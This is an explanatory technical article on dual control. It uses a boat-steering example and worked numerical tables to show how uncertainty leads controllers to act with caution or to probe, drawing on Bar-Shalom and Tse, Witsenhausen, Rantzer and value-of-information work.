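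*Dual Control of Linear Systems from Bilinear Observations* (2026) treats the wider class of problems in which C depends on the command. With one command, C = C₀ + C₁u, and the unknown gain is the case where C₀ = 0, C₁ = 1 and the hidden state never changes. For the boat, take C = 1 + u, with a predicted variance of 2 and N = 1. Staying put reduces the variance to 2/3, and steering by 1 reduces it to 2/9. If she thinks she is one unit to the right of the line, the command that should bring her back is −1. That command makes C zero, so the receiver shows only noise and her variance stays at 2, which is worse than if she had stayed put.

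In these problems, the skipper knows her own command when the reading comes in, so C is a known number and the Kalman filter still applies. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* proves that the belief remains exactly Gaussian and that x̂ and Σ contain everything a policy needs. The filter's Σ is therefore the true variance.

### Sensors that work better in some places

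Now suppose the receiver gets worse away from the centreline, with noise variance N(x) = 1 + x². The reading is still linear in position, and the noise is still Gaussian at each position. But the skipper doesn't know x, so she doesn't know how noisy her reading is. Corva uses the simplest remedy and calculates the noise variance at the predicted position. If she stays at 0, N is 1, the gain is 2/3 and the variance after the reading is 0.67. If she moves to 2, N is 5, the gain is 2/7 and the variance after the reading is 1.43.

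The information gained from a reading can also be measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. For a bell curve, the gain is half the natural logarithm of the factor by which the variance shrinks. Staying put gives ½ ln 3, about 0.55 nats, and moving gives ½ ln(7/5), about 0.17. With the constant noise of the earlier example, both commands give 0.55.

Corva's theorem generalises this to linear dynamics and linear readings with several components. It makes three assumptions:

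- The noise covariance is always positive definite and varies continuously with the state.
- No component of the reading is redundant.
- At least two policies lead to predicted positions where the noise differs.

Under these assumptions, Σ and the filter gain depend on the policy. No ordinary Kalman filter can therefore reproduce the agent's beliefs, even if its designer sets a different noise variance N for each minute before the policy is chosen. A filter that takes Σ from 2 to 0.67 must use N = 1, and one that takes it from 2 to 1.43 must use N = 5, so no single value of N fixed in advance can produce both results.

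The amount of information usually varies with the action too, but with several readings this requires a further assumption. Corva's counterexample has two hidden quantities, each with a predicted variance of 1. The noise variances of their sensors are 1 and 2 at one place, and 2 and 1 at another. The agent gains ½ ln 3 nats at either place, but it learns more about the first quantity at the first place and more about the second quantity at the other. So there can be a dual effect even when every action gives the same total information.

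According to the third assumption, the noise must be the same everywhere the commands can take the boat for the effect to disappear. A change in the filter gain during a trip is not enough to show that the effect is present. If the rudder is broken, the gain still changes as the readings move the estimate, but no command influences it.

Corva's theorem concerns the variance that the approximate filter computes. The exact belief is not a bell curve when the noise depends on the position, and Corva leaves open whether its variance also depends on the control. The example shows how large the gap can be:

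| | u = 0 | u = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance at the predicted position | 1 | 5 |
| Average noise variance over the belief | 3 | 7 |
| Variance that the filter computes | 0.67 | 1.43 |
| Actual mean squared error of that filter | 1.56 | 1.59 |
| Mean squared error of the best linear estimate | 1.20 | 1.56 |

A skipper who expects to be at 0 will usually be somewhere else, where the receiver is worse, so the filter gives the reading too much weight. The filter's variance more than doubles between the two commands, but its actual error hardly changes. Much of the apparent dual effect in this example therefore comes from the approximation. Averaging the noise over the belief makes the effect smaller but does not remove it, as the last row shows. Corva notes that the theorem also holds for this rule.

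For this receiver, the exact belief has a dual effect. At u = 0 its average variance is at most 1.20, because the exact belief gives an estimate at least as good as the best linear one. At u = 10 the noise variance is around 100, and the average variance is at least 1.88 by the Bayesian Cramér–Rao bound, a standard lower bound on estimation error. This doesn't prove that the exact belief has a dual effect for every N(x). Planners use similar approximations in practice. For example, *Stochastic Differential Dynamic Programming for Trajectory Optimization under Partial Observability* (2026) fixes the noise at the planned position, because future readings are unknown during planning.

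Corva also compares two software agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm. A cue near the arm that both agents initially favour indicates which arm holds the reward. In one agent's model, the cue becomes clearer at close range, while in the other's, its noise stays fixed at its starting value. Both agents set off towards the cue, but only the first learns enough from it to cross to the other arm. The noise model can therefore determine what an agent concludes from the same evidence. The result is weaker evidence that the agent seeks information, since the cue was on its way. When Corva moved the cue off the route, the agent's objective did favour the detour by 1.72 nats, but the pull towards the arm was 4.49 nats, so the agent first moved towards the arm.

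A curved relation between position and reading has a similar effect through C, which is in effect the slope of the curve at the skipper's position. Suppose she measures her distance to a beacon on the centreline ahead of her. When she is on the line, a small sideways shift barely changes the distance, so the reading gives almost no information about x. Further from the line, the same shift changes the distance more. *A dual-control effect preserving formulation for nonlinear output-feedback stochastic model predictive control* (2022) uses this to build a practical controller, which approximates a nonlinear system by straight lines along its planned route. The error covariance then depends on the route, so a planner can take that dependence into account.

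### Readings that arrive only sometimes

In many factories and vehicles, sensors share a wireless network with other users, so engineers have them send a measurement only when it seems to matter. *On the Dual Effect in State-Based Scheduling of Networked Control Systems* (Ramesh, Sandberg and colleagues, 2011) describes a scheduler that measures the state exactly and decides at each time step whether to transmit it. In the paper's worked example, the scheduler transmits when the state x is at least 0.5.

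In the boat example, this corresponds to a lookout on the bank who radios the skipper whenever the boat is half a unit or more to the right of the line. After a call, the skipper knows her position exactly. If she hears no call, she knows she is further left than that. Suppose the lookout has just called and the skipper now chooses where to aim, with V = 1 as before.

| Expected next position | Chance of a call | Expected variance afterwards |
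|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

She will know her position better the further right she aims. Ramesh and colleagues prove that scheduling on the state produces a second-order dual effect. In their two-decision example, the certainty-equivalent command is optimal at the second decision but not at the first.

They also prove that the effect vanishes if the schedule depends only on the starting position and the wind, and not on past commands. Rewriting a rule in terms of the wind does not always remove its dependence on the commands. The lookout knows every command, so "call when the boat is past 0.5" is the same as "call when the wind alone has carried it past 0.5 minus the sum of her commands", but the new threshold still moves with the commands. If an engineer treats the calls as independent of the steering, the calculated first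 command differs from the optimal one. A schedule that ignores the commands makes the design simpler, but Ramesh and colleagues point out that a schedule with a dual effect may achieve a lower cost. The optimal controller is hard to find in that case. According to *Foundations of Value of Information*, it can be nonlinear, with no closed-form solution, even when the system is linear.

Coarse readings behave in much the same way. *Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control*, by Rabi, Ramesh and Johansson, considers a sensor that can send only one of three symbols, "below −1.6", "between" and "above 1.6". The state starts at exactly 2, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.7, and the cost weights on the first position and on control are both 0.01. The certainty-equivalent first command is −1.33. The best one is about −0.5, which leaves the expected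 position close to the 1.6 threshold, where the symbol is most informative, and lowers the expected cost from 0.85 to 0.73. The gain was negligible with the sign sensor of the previous section. It is larger here because control and the first position carry little weight compared with the final error, so better information reduces the total cost much more.

The result changes if the engineer designs the sensor's coding rule together with the controller and lets the thresholds move from minute to minute. The engineer can then match a shift of the boat with an equal shift of the thresholds, so no position is more informative than another. Rabi and colleagues prove that certainty-equivalent commands are optimal for this joint problem, even though the dual effect remains. These commands are no longer optimal in general if the engineer has to choose the thresholds from a limited set or the controller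 has to hold its commands for several steps.

In the joint design, the designer can choose the control rule without considering how commands affect information, but the sensor's best coding rule still depends on the control objective. That coding rule minimises a weighted sum of squared estimation errors, with the weights W from the previous section, which come from the objective's penalties on position and control.

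### Actions that only inform

In the examples so far, one command both acts on the system and provides information about it. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) describe a problem in which different actions serve these two purposes. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, for a penalty of 1. It then hears the tiger on the correct side 85 per cent of the time, and listening doesn't change where the tiger is. Opening a door gives the agent no information that is useful for later, because the tiger then moves behind one of the doors at random.

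At the start, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and opening one gives an average reward of −45. After the agent hears the tiger once on the left, the chance that it is there rises to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door then gives an average of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is worse than the −1 for listening again. If the agent hears the tiger on the left a second time, the chance rises to 0.97, and opening the right-hand door gives about 6.7 on average. When the agent can go on for a long time, the best policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65 per cent accurate, the difference has to reach five.

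With two actions left, the best policy always begins by listening, however sure the agent already is of the tiger's location. Opening a door first would reset the problem, and with one action left and no idea where the tiger is, the agent's best choice would be to listen. It does better to listen first and keep the option of opening a door for the last action.

The effect disappears if listening is no better than guessing, or if the agent hears the same sounds whatever it does, because its actions then have no influence on what it learns. When listening is 85 per cent accurate, the agent can follow the optimal policy without calculating probabilities. It counts how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than the other, and opens the opposite door when the difference reaches two. That threshold depends on the accuracy of listening, the two payoffs for opening a door and the penalty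 for listening.

Many practical problems combine the two kinds of action. In *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control*, Bayer, Ben Naamia and colleagues (2026) give the controller one control that moves the system and another that acts only on the observations, for example by setting a sensor or triggering a measurement. They write that separation fails when the control policy affects how observations arise. That holds in general, but in the boat example the failure is limited.

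Suppose the skipper can pay for an accurate reading, with N = 1, and otherwise gets one with N = 4. Starting from a predicted variance of 2, the accurate reading reduces the variance to 2/3, and the other reduces it to 4/3. At the last decision, where W is 1/2, the accurate reading is therefore worth 1/3 more. Neither her position nor her steering affects this calculation, so she can decide which readings to buy before leaving harbour, and then steer by −Lx̂ throughout. Her prices influence which readings she buys, but steering is still a separate problem. With the receiver that gets worse away from the line, she could no longer make the two decisions separately, because where she steers would also affect how much a reading is worth.

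### Two problems that look similar

In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen published a small problem with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost in which no linear rule is optimal. Control theorists often cite it as an example of separation failing. In the boat version, a pilot and a skipper cannot talk to each other. The pilot sees the position exactly and may steer, which adds 0.04 per squared unit to their shared cost. The skipper then sees the new position through a receiver with N = 1 and corrects it, which adds nothing. The shared cost also includes the squared distance from the line that remains at the end.

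Suppose the boat's starting position has a variance of 25. If the pilot follows a linear rule, the lowest cost the two can achieve is about 0.96. If they instead agree beforehand that the pilot will always steer to +5 when the boat is on the right and to −5 when it is on the left, the skipper can tell these positions apart almost without error. The cost then falls to about 0.40, nearly all of it from the pilot's steering. The pilot's command moves the boat and also makes its position easier to read, which looks like a dual effect.

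The difficulty arises because the skipper doesn't know what the pilot saw or did. If one person did both jobs and remembered the first, she would know the position exactly, and the free correction would bring the cost to zero. In the other problems in this section, a single agent remembers everything and is still uncertain. Corva draws the same distinction. Bayer and colleagues describe Witsenhausen's problem as having a single nonlinearity, but its dynamics and readings are linear, and its unusual feature is that the skipper lacks the pilot's information. Bansal and Basar (1987), in *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited*, studied a family of problems that includes Witsenhausen's. They showed that even when the two know different things, a linear solution is optimal whenever the cost contains no product of the two decisions. Witsenhausen's cost contains such a product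 because the skipper's correction has to match the position that the pilot chose.

Costly attention is a different case. Suppose the skipper has several instruments that work equally well wherever the boat is, but she has time to read only one each minute. Her choice of instrument affects what she knows and should depend on her goal. But all the readings are available, and steering differently would not make any of them more accurate. She is limited by how much she can process. The three-symbol sensor is similar, since it detects the state perfectly but can transmit only a little of that information. Reading an instrument resembles listening for the tiger in that both take time and leave the world unchanged. But a faster reader could take in all the instruments at once, while an agent that could think faster would still have to listen at the door.

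## Caution and probing in a worked two-step problem

The skipper of the unfamiliar boat has two reasons to depart from the certainty-equivalent command. She can probe with a large command, which shows her how the boat responds, but a small command is more cautious because the effect of any error in her estimate of that response grows with the size of the command.

Caution matters even when only one decision is left. Suppose a current will carry the boat to d = 3.5 units right of the line unless she acts, and a command u moves it by bu. Her belief about b has mean b̂ = −0.5 and variance s = 0.5, so she expects a positive command to push the boat left. Leaving out the wind, the expected cost is

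Ru² + E[(d + bu)²] = d² + 2b̂du + (R + b̂² + s)u²

which is smallest at

u = −b̂d/(R + b̂² + s)

With R = 1 this is 1. The certainty-equivalent skipper treats b as exactly −0.5, so s = 0, and steers by 1.4. Uncertainty about b has the same effect on the command as raising the control penalty from R to R + s.

As Klenske and Hennig (2015) explain in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, a skipper who relied on this rule for a whole trip could get stuck. If s is very large, the rule gives a command close to zero, even when she is far from the line. Such a command reveals almost nothing about b, so s stays large and the next command is also close to zero. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon.

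Certainty equivalence has a different weakness. Suppose she always steers by u = −0.6x in a boat that follows next x = ax + bu + v, with both a and b unknown. Each new position depends on a and b only through a − 0.6b. This is 0.4 for a boat with a = 1 and b = 1, and also for one with a = 1.3 and b = 1.5, so she could never tell the two apart while steering this way. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) makes the general point that, in linear systems, a learner that always uses the best controller for its current estimate may keep collecting data that cannot reveal the estimate's errors.

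### Learning by accident and learning on purpose

*Adaptive Dual Control Methods* (Tse, 1974) treats feedback policies as a special case of closed-loop policies. A feedback policy plans as though no more readings will come, whereas a closed-loop policy anticipates later readings.

Certainty equivalence is a feedback policy, and so is the cautious rule when a skipper applies it minute by minute, updating b̂ and s after each reading but planning as though s will not change. She learns about b, but Tse calls this learning accidental because she did not consider it when choosing the command.

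To learn on purpose, she has to know how useful a reading will be before she has it. With a prior variance of 0.5 for b and a wind variance of 0.2, a command u leaves her with a variance of

1/(2 + 5u²)

whatever position she then observes. This is the formula for the unknown gain from the previous section with different numbers. Statisticians call such reasoning about data that have not yet arrived preposterior analysis.

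### The cost in three parts

Bar-Shalom and Tse built an approximate closed-loop policy from this idea. For each command that the controller might give, it predicts where the system would go and attaches the plan that would be best from there if nothing were uncertain. It then works out, to second order, how much uncertainty adds to the cost of that plan. The total has three parts:

- The deterministic part is the cost if everything goes as the current estimates predict.
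- The caution part comes from uncertainty that the controller already has, plus noise still to come. The present command cannot remove this uncertainty, but it can make it matter more or less.
- The probing part comes from the uncertainty that will remain when later decisions fall due. It corresponds to the sum of later WΣ terms in the derivation of the expected cost, and its weights are never negative, so a command that reduces later uncertainty reduces this part.

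The controller searches for the command with the lowest total. For the unfamiliar boat, caution favors a smaller u and probing favors a larger one, because both effects arise from the product bu. A larger u multiplies the effect of uncertainty about b on the next position, but it also makes b easier to estimate from that position.

Their test problem has two commands and one unknown number:

next x = ax + bu + c + v

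The controller knows a and c and sees x exactly. In the boat's terms, c is a steady current, and a below 1 means that something draws the boat part of the way back to the line each minute. The boat starts at x₀ = 0, the commands are u₀ and u₁, and the cost is

½(x₁² + x₂² + Ru₀² + Ru₁²)

### Case I: caution dominates

In the first of the seven cases, a = 0.7, c = 3.5, R = 1, the wind has variance 0.2, and b has prior mean −0.5 and variance 0.5.

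A certainty-equivalent skipper expects x₁ = 3.5 − 0.5u₀. From there the boat would drift to 0.7x₁ + 3.5 = 5.95 − 0.35u₀. The best second command, with its fuel, leaves her paying R/(R + b̂²) = 0.8 of the square of that drift. Her total is

½[(3.5 − 0.5u₀)² + u₀² + 0.8(5.95 − 0.35u₀)²]

and it is smallest at u₀ = 2.53.

A cautious skipper averages over b and assumes that she will learn nothing about it before the second command. The terms for x₁ and for fuel become 12.25 − 3.5u₀ + 1.75u₀², and the fraction 0.8 becomes 1.5/1.75, or about 0.86. The drift is now uncertain too. Her best first command is 1.71.

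Finding the best first command requires simulation. In each run, Bar-Shalom and Tse drew a gust of wind and a value of b from the prior, applied the chosen u₀, and updated the belief about b from the resulting x₁. They then chose the second command by the cautious rule, which is optimal when no decisions follow. They averaged the cost over 10,000 runs, using the same random numbers for every u₀ to make the comparison fair, and searched for the u₀ with the lowest average.

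| First command in Case I | Variance of x₁ | Variance of b afterwards | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 (their closed-loop algorithm) | 1.08 | 0.092 | 17.350 |
| 1.63 (best found) | 1.53 | 0.065 | 17.230 |
| 1.71 (cautious) | 1.66 | 0.060 | 17.239 |
| 2.53 (certainty-equivalent) | 3.40 | 0.029 | 18.158 |

The skipper learns most about b from the certainty-equivalent command, but it makes her next position more than twice as uncertain as the best command does, and its cost is about 5 per cent higher. Caution outweighs probing here, so the best command is well below 2.53.

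It is even slightly below the cautious command, although probing might seem to call for a larger one. A command of 1.71 already reduces the variance of b from 0.5 to 0.06, so a larger one would reveal little more about b. A skipper who expects to know b well by the second minute can also correct a bad position more easily then, so she has less reason to use a large command now.

### Case IV: doing nothing teaches nothing

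In the fourth case, b has a prior mean of 0 and the penalty on control is lower, with R = 0.2. The skipper knows that the rudder has some effect, but not which way it will push the boat. The certainty-equivalent first command is 0 because it treats b as exactly 0, which would make the rudder useless. The cautious command is also 0.

The cost of doing nothing is easy to work out by hand. With u₀ = 0, the position after the first minute is 3.5 plus the wind, and its mean square is

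3.5² + 0.2 = 12.45

This position carries no information about b, so b̂ is still 0, and the second command is also 0. The boat then drifts to 0.7x₁ + 3.5 plus more wind, which is 5.95 on average. The mean square is

5.95² + 0.7² × 0.2 + 0.2 = 35.70

Half of the sum is 24.08. The simulated average was 24.10, with a standard error of 0.08.

If she gives some command u₀ instead, the first minute becomes more expensive. The fuel costs 0.2u₀², and the unknown push adds 0.5u₀² to the mean square of x₁. In return, x₁ tells her about b, and she can use this when she gives the second command. After the second minute she pays, on average, the mean of

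(0.7x₁ + 3.5)² × (R + s)/(R + s + b̂²)

plus the variance of the wind, where b̂ and s are now her updated mean and variance. Averaging over the possible values of x₁ by numerical integration gives the following costs.

| First command in Case IV | Variance of b afterwards | Cost of the first minute | Cost of the second minute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 6.23 | 17.85 | 24.08 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 6.58 | 11.65 | 18.23 |
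| 1.67 | 0.06 | 7.20 | 10.38 | 17.58 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 9.38 | 9.79 | 19.16 |

The best command that Bar-Shalom and Tse found was 1.67, with a simulated cost of 17.60. Compared with doing nothing, it raises the cost by about 1 in the first minute and lowers it by about 7.5 in the second. A command of −1.67 would do equally well, because the skipper doesn't know which way either command will move the boat. All of the improvement comes from learning. The push is as likely to send the boat further from the line as to bring it back, so a skipper who gave the command and then ignored how the boat responded would do worse than one who did nothing.

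### When the elaborate methods helped

Bar-Shalom and Tse also ran two other learning algorithms, by MacRae and by Chow. The table gives the average cost in all seven cases.

| Case | Settings | Certainty-equivalent | Cautious | MacRae | Chow | Closed-loop algorithm | Best found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | As above | 18.158 | 17.239 | 17.246 | 17.396 | 17.350 | 17.230 |
| II | Case I with R = 0.2 | 17.178 | 12.533 | 12.530 | 13.100 | 12.652 | 12.497 |
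| III | Case II with wind variance 1 | 18.474 | 14.554 | 14.633 | 14.550 | 15.070 | 14.538 |
| IV | Case II with b̂ = 0 | 24.10 | 24.10 | 24.10 | 24.10 | 18.70 | 17.60 |
| V | Case II with c = 1 and wind variance 0.5 | 2.114 | 1.889 | 1.888 | 1.921 | 1.933 | 1.881 |
| VI | Case V with a = 0.25 | 1.563 | 1.414 | 1.411 | 1.467 | 1.422 | 1.411 |
| VII | Case VI with wind variance 0.2 and no cost on x₁ | 0.656 | 0.633 | 0.680 | 0.659 | 0.681 | 0.605 |

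The cautious rule, which does not anticipate learning, beat the closed-loop algorithm in six of the seven cases. In Cases I to III, V and VI it came within about half a per cent of the best command. Bar-Shalom and Tse concluded that none of the algorithms was superior to the others, and attributed the cautious rule's good performance to the short horizon and to accidental learning. In most of the cases the boat needs a push anyway, and that push reveals b. Case IV has no accidental learning, and only the closed-loop algorithm acted there. Its command of 2.40 was too large, but it secured most of the available saving.

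Certainty equivalence lost about as much in Case II, where it was too bold, as in Case IV, where it was too passive. In Case II the penalty on control was small, and the controller's first command was 5.30 when the best was 2.46. The size of the loss alone does not show which error the controller made.

Bar-Shalom and Tse write that caution dominates in every case except IV, but their figures for Case VII do not fit this. The certainty-equivalent command in that case is 0.34, while the best command is 0.85. The first position carries no penalty, so the skipper can experiment in the first minute and be penalized only for the fuel.

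Two minutes leave the controller little time to use what it learns. Tse had reported a longer test, in which a controller had to bring a system with six unknown parameters to a target in twenty steps. Over twenty runs, the average cost was 114 for certainty equivalence, 14 for the dual algorithm and 6 for a controller that knew the parameters. Twenty runs is a small sample, and the certainty-equivalent controller's costs had a standard deviation of 140, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. On a mainframe of the time, each run took 6 seconds of computing with certainty equivalence and 45 with the dual algorithm.

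### Why exact solutions are rare

The two-step problem is solvable because it has only one command to search over. With more steps, the skipper needs to know the cost of every state she might be in at each later step, and under a dual effect that state includes her belief.

For one unknown gain, a situation consists of three numbers: the position, b̂ and s. Tse's test system had three state components and six unknown parameters. Even if a bell curve approximates the belief acceptably, describing it takes 9 means and 45 variances and covariances. A table with ten values for each of these 54 numbers would have 10⁵⁴ entries. Working with formulas instead of a table is also difficult. Once b is part of the state, the product bu makes a linear system nonlinear, and Klenske and Hennig note that the expected later cost involves ratios of polynomials whose degree grows with each further step.

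Small problems can still be solved numerically. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, did this for a version of the unknown-gain problem, with beliefs described by a mean m and variance P. The command that looks best for the present step is u = m. They covered the possible beliefs with a grid of 121 by 81 points and tried 401 commands at each. The optimal command stays close to m when m is large or P is small. When m is close to zero and P is large, as in Case IV but with an infinite horizon, the optimal command is larger in magnitude than m, because u = m would reveal little. To make the problem tractable, they replaced the bell-shaped noise in the belief's updates with a coin toss between two values that has the same mean and variance. They have not yet established how close their solution is to that of the original problem.

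### Implicit and explicit methods

When engineers cannot solve a dual control problem exactly, they approximate the solution in one of two ways. Implicit methods, such as Bar-Shalom and Tse's algorithm, approximate the dynamic programme, so the controller probes to the extent that probing lowers the expected cost. Explicit methods start from a controller that does not probe and add a term to its cost function that rewards gathering information.

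Explicit methods are easier to compute. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026), for example, adds an exploration bonus to a linear-quadratic problem while keeping the design calculation about as simple as before. The bonus is hard to choose, however. In Case IV, suppose the skipper adds 5 times the variance of b after the first minute to the certainty-equivalent cost. Her first command becomes 1.66, almost exactly right. In Case I, the same bonus moves the certainty-equivalent command from 2.53 to 2.61, farther from the best command of 1.63. The bonus rewards learning but does not account for the risk, and it gives a unit of variance the same value in both problems.

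Sometimes an exploration term appears without anyone adding it. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) considers a controller that has to keep a system's output y at the best operating point γ, which it does not know. If γ̄ is its current estimate, the expected squared miss is

E[(y − γ)²] = E[(y − γ̄)²] + E[(γ − γ̄)²]

The first term rewards moving to where the optimum seems to be, and the second rewards becoming more certain of where it is. The designer does not have to choose their relative weight, because both come from the task's cost function.

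### Planning against the worst case

All of these methods start from a probability distribution over the unknown parameters. If the skipper has no distribution she trusts, she can take the minimax approach and look for a policy that does as well as possible when an opponent chooses both the boat's response and the wind. According to *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026), classical robust adaptive control aims for stability under large uncertainty but does not certify that a policy is the best possible in the worst case. Anders Rantzer, a control theorist at Lund University, has found explicit dual controllers for two minimax problems.

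Rantzer (2025), in *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*, studies systems in which control carries no penalty and acts on every component of the state with known strength but unknown sign. How the state evolves without control is also unknown, except that its distance from the target changes by a known factor α. In the boat example, the skipper knows how large a command would bring her back to the line, but not whether it should go left or right.

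Under the optimal policy, she compares the evidence from past data with a threshold, 2α²x². If the evidence reaches it, she treats the most likely model as true and gives the certainty-equivalent command. Otherwise she randomises, with a mean square command of α²x². With no evidence, she can toss a coin between αx and −αx. One of these commands brings the boat to the line, apart from the effect of the wind, and the other doubles its distance, so the mean squared distance is 2α²x². If she always chose the same direction, the opponent would pick the boat for which it is wrong, and she would face 4α²x². With evidence at half the threshold, she would choose the more likely direction three times out of four. The threshold rises with x, so she needs more evidence to stop randomising when she is far from the line. Rantzer notes that two inequalities in the proof of this rule still need elaboration.

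*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) keeps a single control input and assumes that the system's behaviour without control is known. Control is now penalised, and its effect can be any vector, of either sign, within given bounds. The policy follows the same pattern: it adds a random component while data are insufficient, then becomes a deterministic certainty-equivalent controller. In a simulated unstable system, the controller does nothing for three steps, because exploring is not yet worthwhile in that part of the state space. It then randomises for one step and learns the parameters quickly. Rantzer solves an inequality version of the dynamic programme rather than the exact one, so the result guarantees a bound on the cost but, despite the paper's title, does not rule out a policy with a lower cost.

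The randomness is a response to the opponent. In Case IV the skipper has a distribution over b, and a random first command cannot beat the best fixed one, because its expected cost is an average of the expected costs of fixed commands.

### Bayesian reinforcement learning

Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same problem through reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In the Bayesian version, the agent keeps a probability distribution over how its environment works and takes into account, when planning, that its actions will change that distribution. Klenske and Hennig identify this with Feldbaum's dual control because in both, the physical state and the unknown parameters form a single larger state, and optimal control of that larger state gives the best trade-off between exploring and exploiting.

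Most practical reinforcement learning uses simpler methods, such as a bonus for uncertain options or a plan that is optimal for one model drawn at random from the agent's distribution over models. Klenske and Hennig point out that these methods can work well when the agent can restart many times in the same environment. But the methods don't model how an action will change later beliefs, which matters more when the agent has only one continuous run and can't undo a bad experiment.

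Klenske and Hennig revived the approximate dual algorithm that Tse and Bar-Shalom published in 1973 and extended it to more flexible models, including small neural networks. In one simulation, a controller first has to hold a cart still on an uneven track whose shape it does not know. For the next few steps, the cart's position does not matter. The cart then has to move precisely to one side and back, then to the other side and back, with heavy penalties for any error. The certainty-equivalent controller hardly moved the cart early on, so it had a poor model when the precise phase began. A controller with an exploration bonus experimented from the start, when errors were penalized. The dual controller waited to experiment until the cart's position did not matter.

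Over 50 runs, the average cost was 2.49 for certainty equivalence, 2.64 with the bonus, 1.96 for the dual controller and 1.75 for a controller that had already learned the track. On a two-step problem much like Bar-Shalom and Tse's, the dual controller averaged 0.77 and certainty equivalence 0.84, a difference too small for 50 runs to distinguish from chance. The dual controller had more to gain on the cart problem because it could use the cost function to identify when a mistake would carry no penalty.

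## Why what is worth learning depends on the objective

In the cart simulation, the cost function determined when an experiment was cheap. A cost function can also determine which experiments are worth making at all. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Actions differ in what they reveal.
2. Revealing actions cost something.
3. Information is worth only what it improves in later decisions.
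4. The objective measures that improvement.

If all four are true, two agents with the same beliefs and abilities but different objectives will generally have reason to run different experiments and will end up knowing different things.

The argument requires that actions differ in what they reveal, which is nearly the definition of a dual effect. It does not apply to the skipper with the ordinary receiver, whose steering never changes what she will know. When actions differ in this way, one may leave less uncertainty than another, or two may leave equal amounts of uncertainty about different things. The example below is of the second kind.

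### Two levers

A skipper borrows a boat with two unfamiliar levers. One unit on the first lever moves the boat sideways by b₁, and one unit on the second moves it along the channel by b₂. She doesn't know either number, or even which way each lever pushes. Her belief about each is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the two are independent. While the boat is still moored, she can push one lever by u and measure the pull on the rope,

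y = bu + noise

where the noise has variance 1. The test uses 0.5u² of fuel and leaves the boat where it is. After casting off she gives one command w, which is free. If her goal is to reach the centreline, three units to the side, the final cost is (b₁w + 3)². If it is to reach a buoy three units along the channel, the final cost is (b₂w + 3)².

Without a test, any push is as likely to take her away from the target as towards it, so she stays put and pays 9. If she tests the lever that matters, her belief about its gain has some new mean m and the variance s = 1/(1 + u²), by the formula for an unknown gain. A command w then has the expected cost

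(m² + s)w² + 6mw + 9

which is smallest at w = −3m/(m² + s), where it equals 9s/(m² + s). She doesn't know m before the test, but she knows its distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 − s. Averaging over it gives the following costs.

| Test of the lever that matters | Fuel | Variance of its gain afterwards | Expected final cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
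| u = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.90 | 6.40 |
| u = 1.7 | 1.45 | 0.26 | 4.39 | 5.83 |
| u = 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 3.94 | 5.94 |
| u = 3 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 2.94 | 7.44 |

The best test is near u = 1.7. Testing the other lever with u = 2 uses 2 units of fuel and leaves the final cost at 9. The total of 11 is worse than with no test.

Suppose one skipper is heading for the centreline and another for the buoy, and each tests her own lever with u = 2. The first ends up with variances of 0.2 for b₁ and 1 for b₂, and the second with 1 and 0.2. Both have gained ½ ln 5 ≈ 0.80 nats of information. They started with the same beliefs, had the same tests available with the same penalties, and used the same update rule, so the difference in what they know comes entirely from their different destinations.

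### What an observation is worth

The decision analyst Ronald Howard introduced the value of information in 1966. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) defines the value of a variable as the best expected result an agent can get if it observes the variable, minus the best it can get if it does not. In the paper's simplest example, an agent earns 1 for matching a fair coin toss. The agent can always match the coin if it sees the toss, but only half the time otherwise, so seeing the coin is worth 0.5.

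For the skipper heading for the centreline, the reading from a test of the first lever with u = 2 is worth 9 − 3.94 = 5.06. This is more than the 2 units of fuel the test uses, so she should run it. Knowing b₁ exactly would be worth 9, because she could then remove the whole offset. The same reading is worth 0 to the skipper heading for the buoy. It would also be worth 0 to the first skipper if her boat were already on the centreline, since she would stay there whatever the reading was.

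Statisticians use the same calculation when they plan trials. *Using Prior Studies to Design Experiments* (You, 2026) builds on Dennis Lindley's 1972 framework, in which a researcher chooses a design, sees the data and then acts. The value of a design is the expected result of the best action after the data arrive. The paper applies this to trials that share a limited budget among subgroups, using earlier studies to form a prior for the treatment's effect in each one. If the aim is to estimate the average effect accurately, the best design depends on how uncertain the effect is in each subgroup. If the aim is to benefit the people in the trial, it depends on how large the expected effect is. If the aim is to decide well afterwards whether to adopt the treatment, it depends on both. With data from Project STAR, a class-size experiment in Tennessee, the three aims lead to qualitatively different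 designs for a new site.

But people often want to know things without having a decision in mind. Lindley had earlier proposed a measure for this purpose, based on Claude Shannon's theory of communication. It gives the amount of information an experiment provides about an unknown quantity, regardless of how anyone uses that information. Philosophers also distinguish the pragmatic value of gathering evidence from its epistemic value. Pettigrew (2024), for example, discusses them in separate chapters of *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*.

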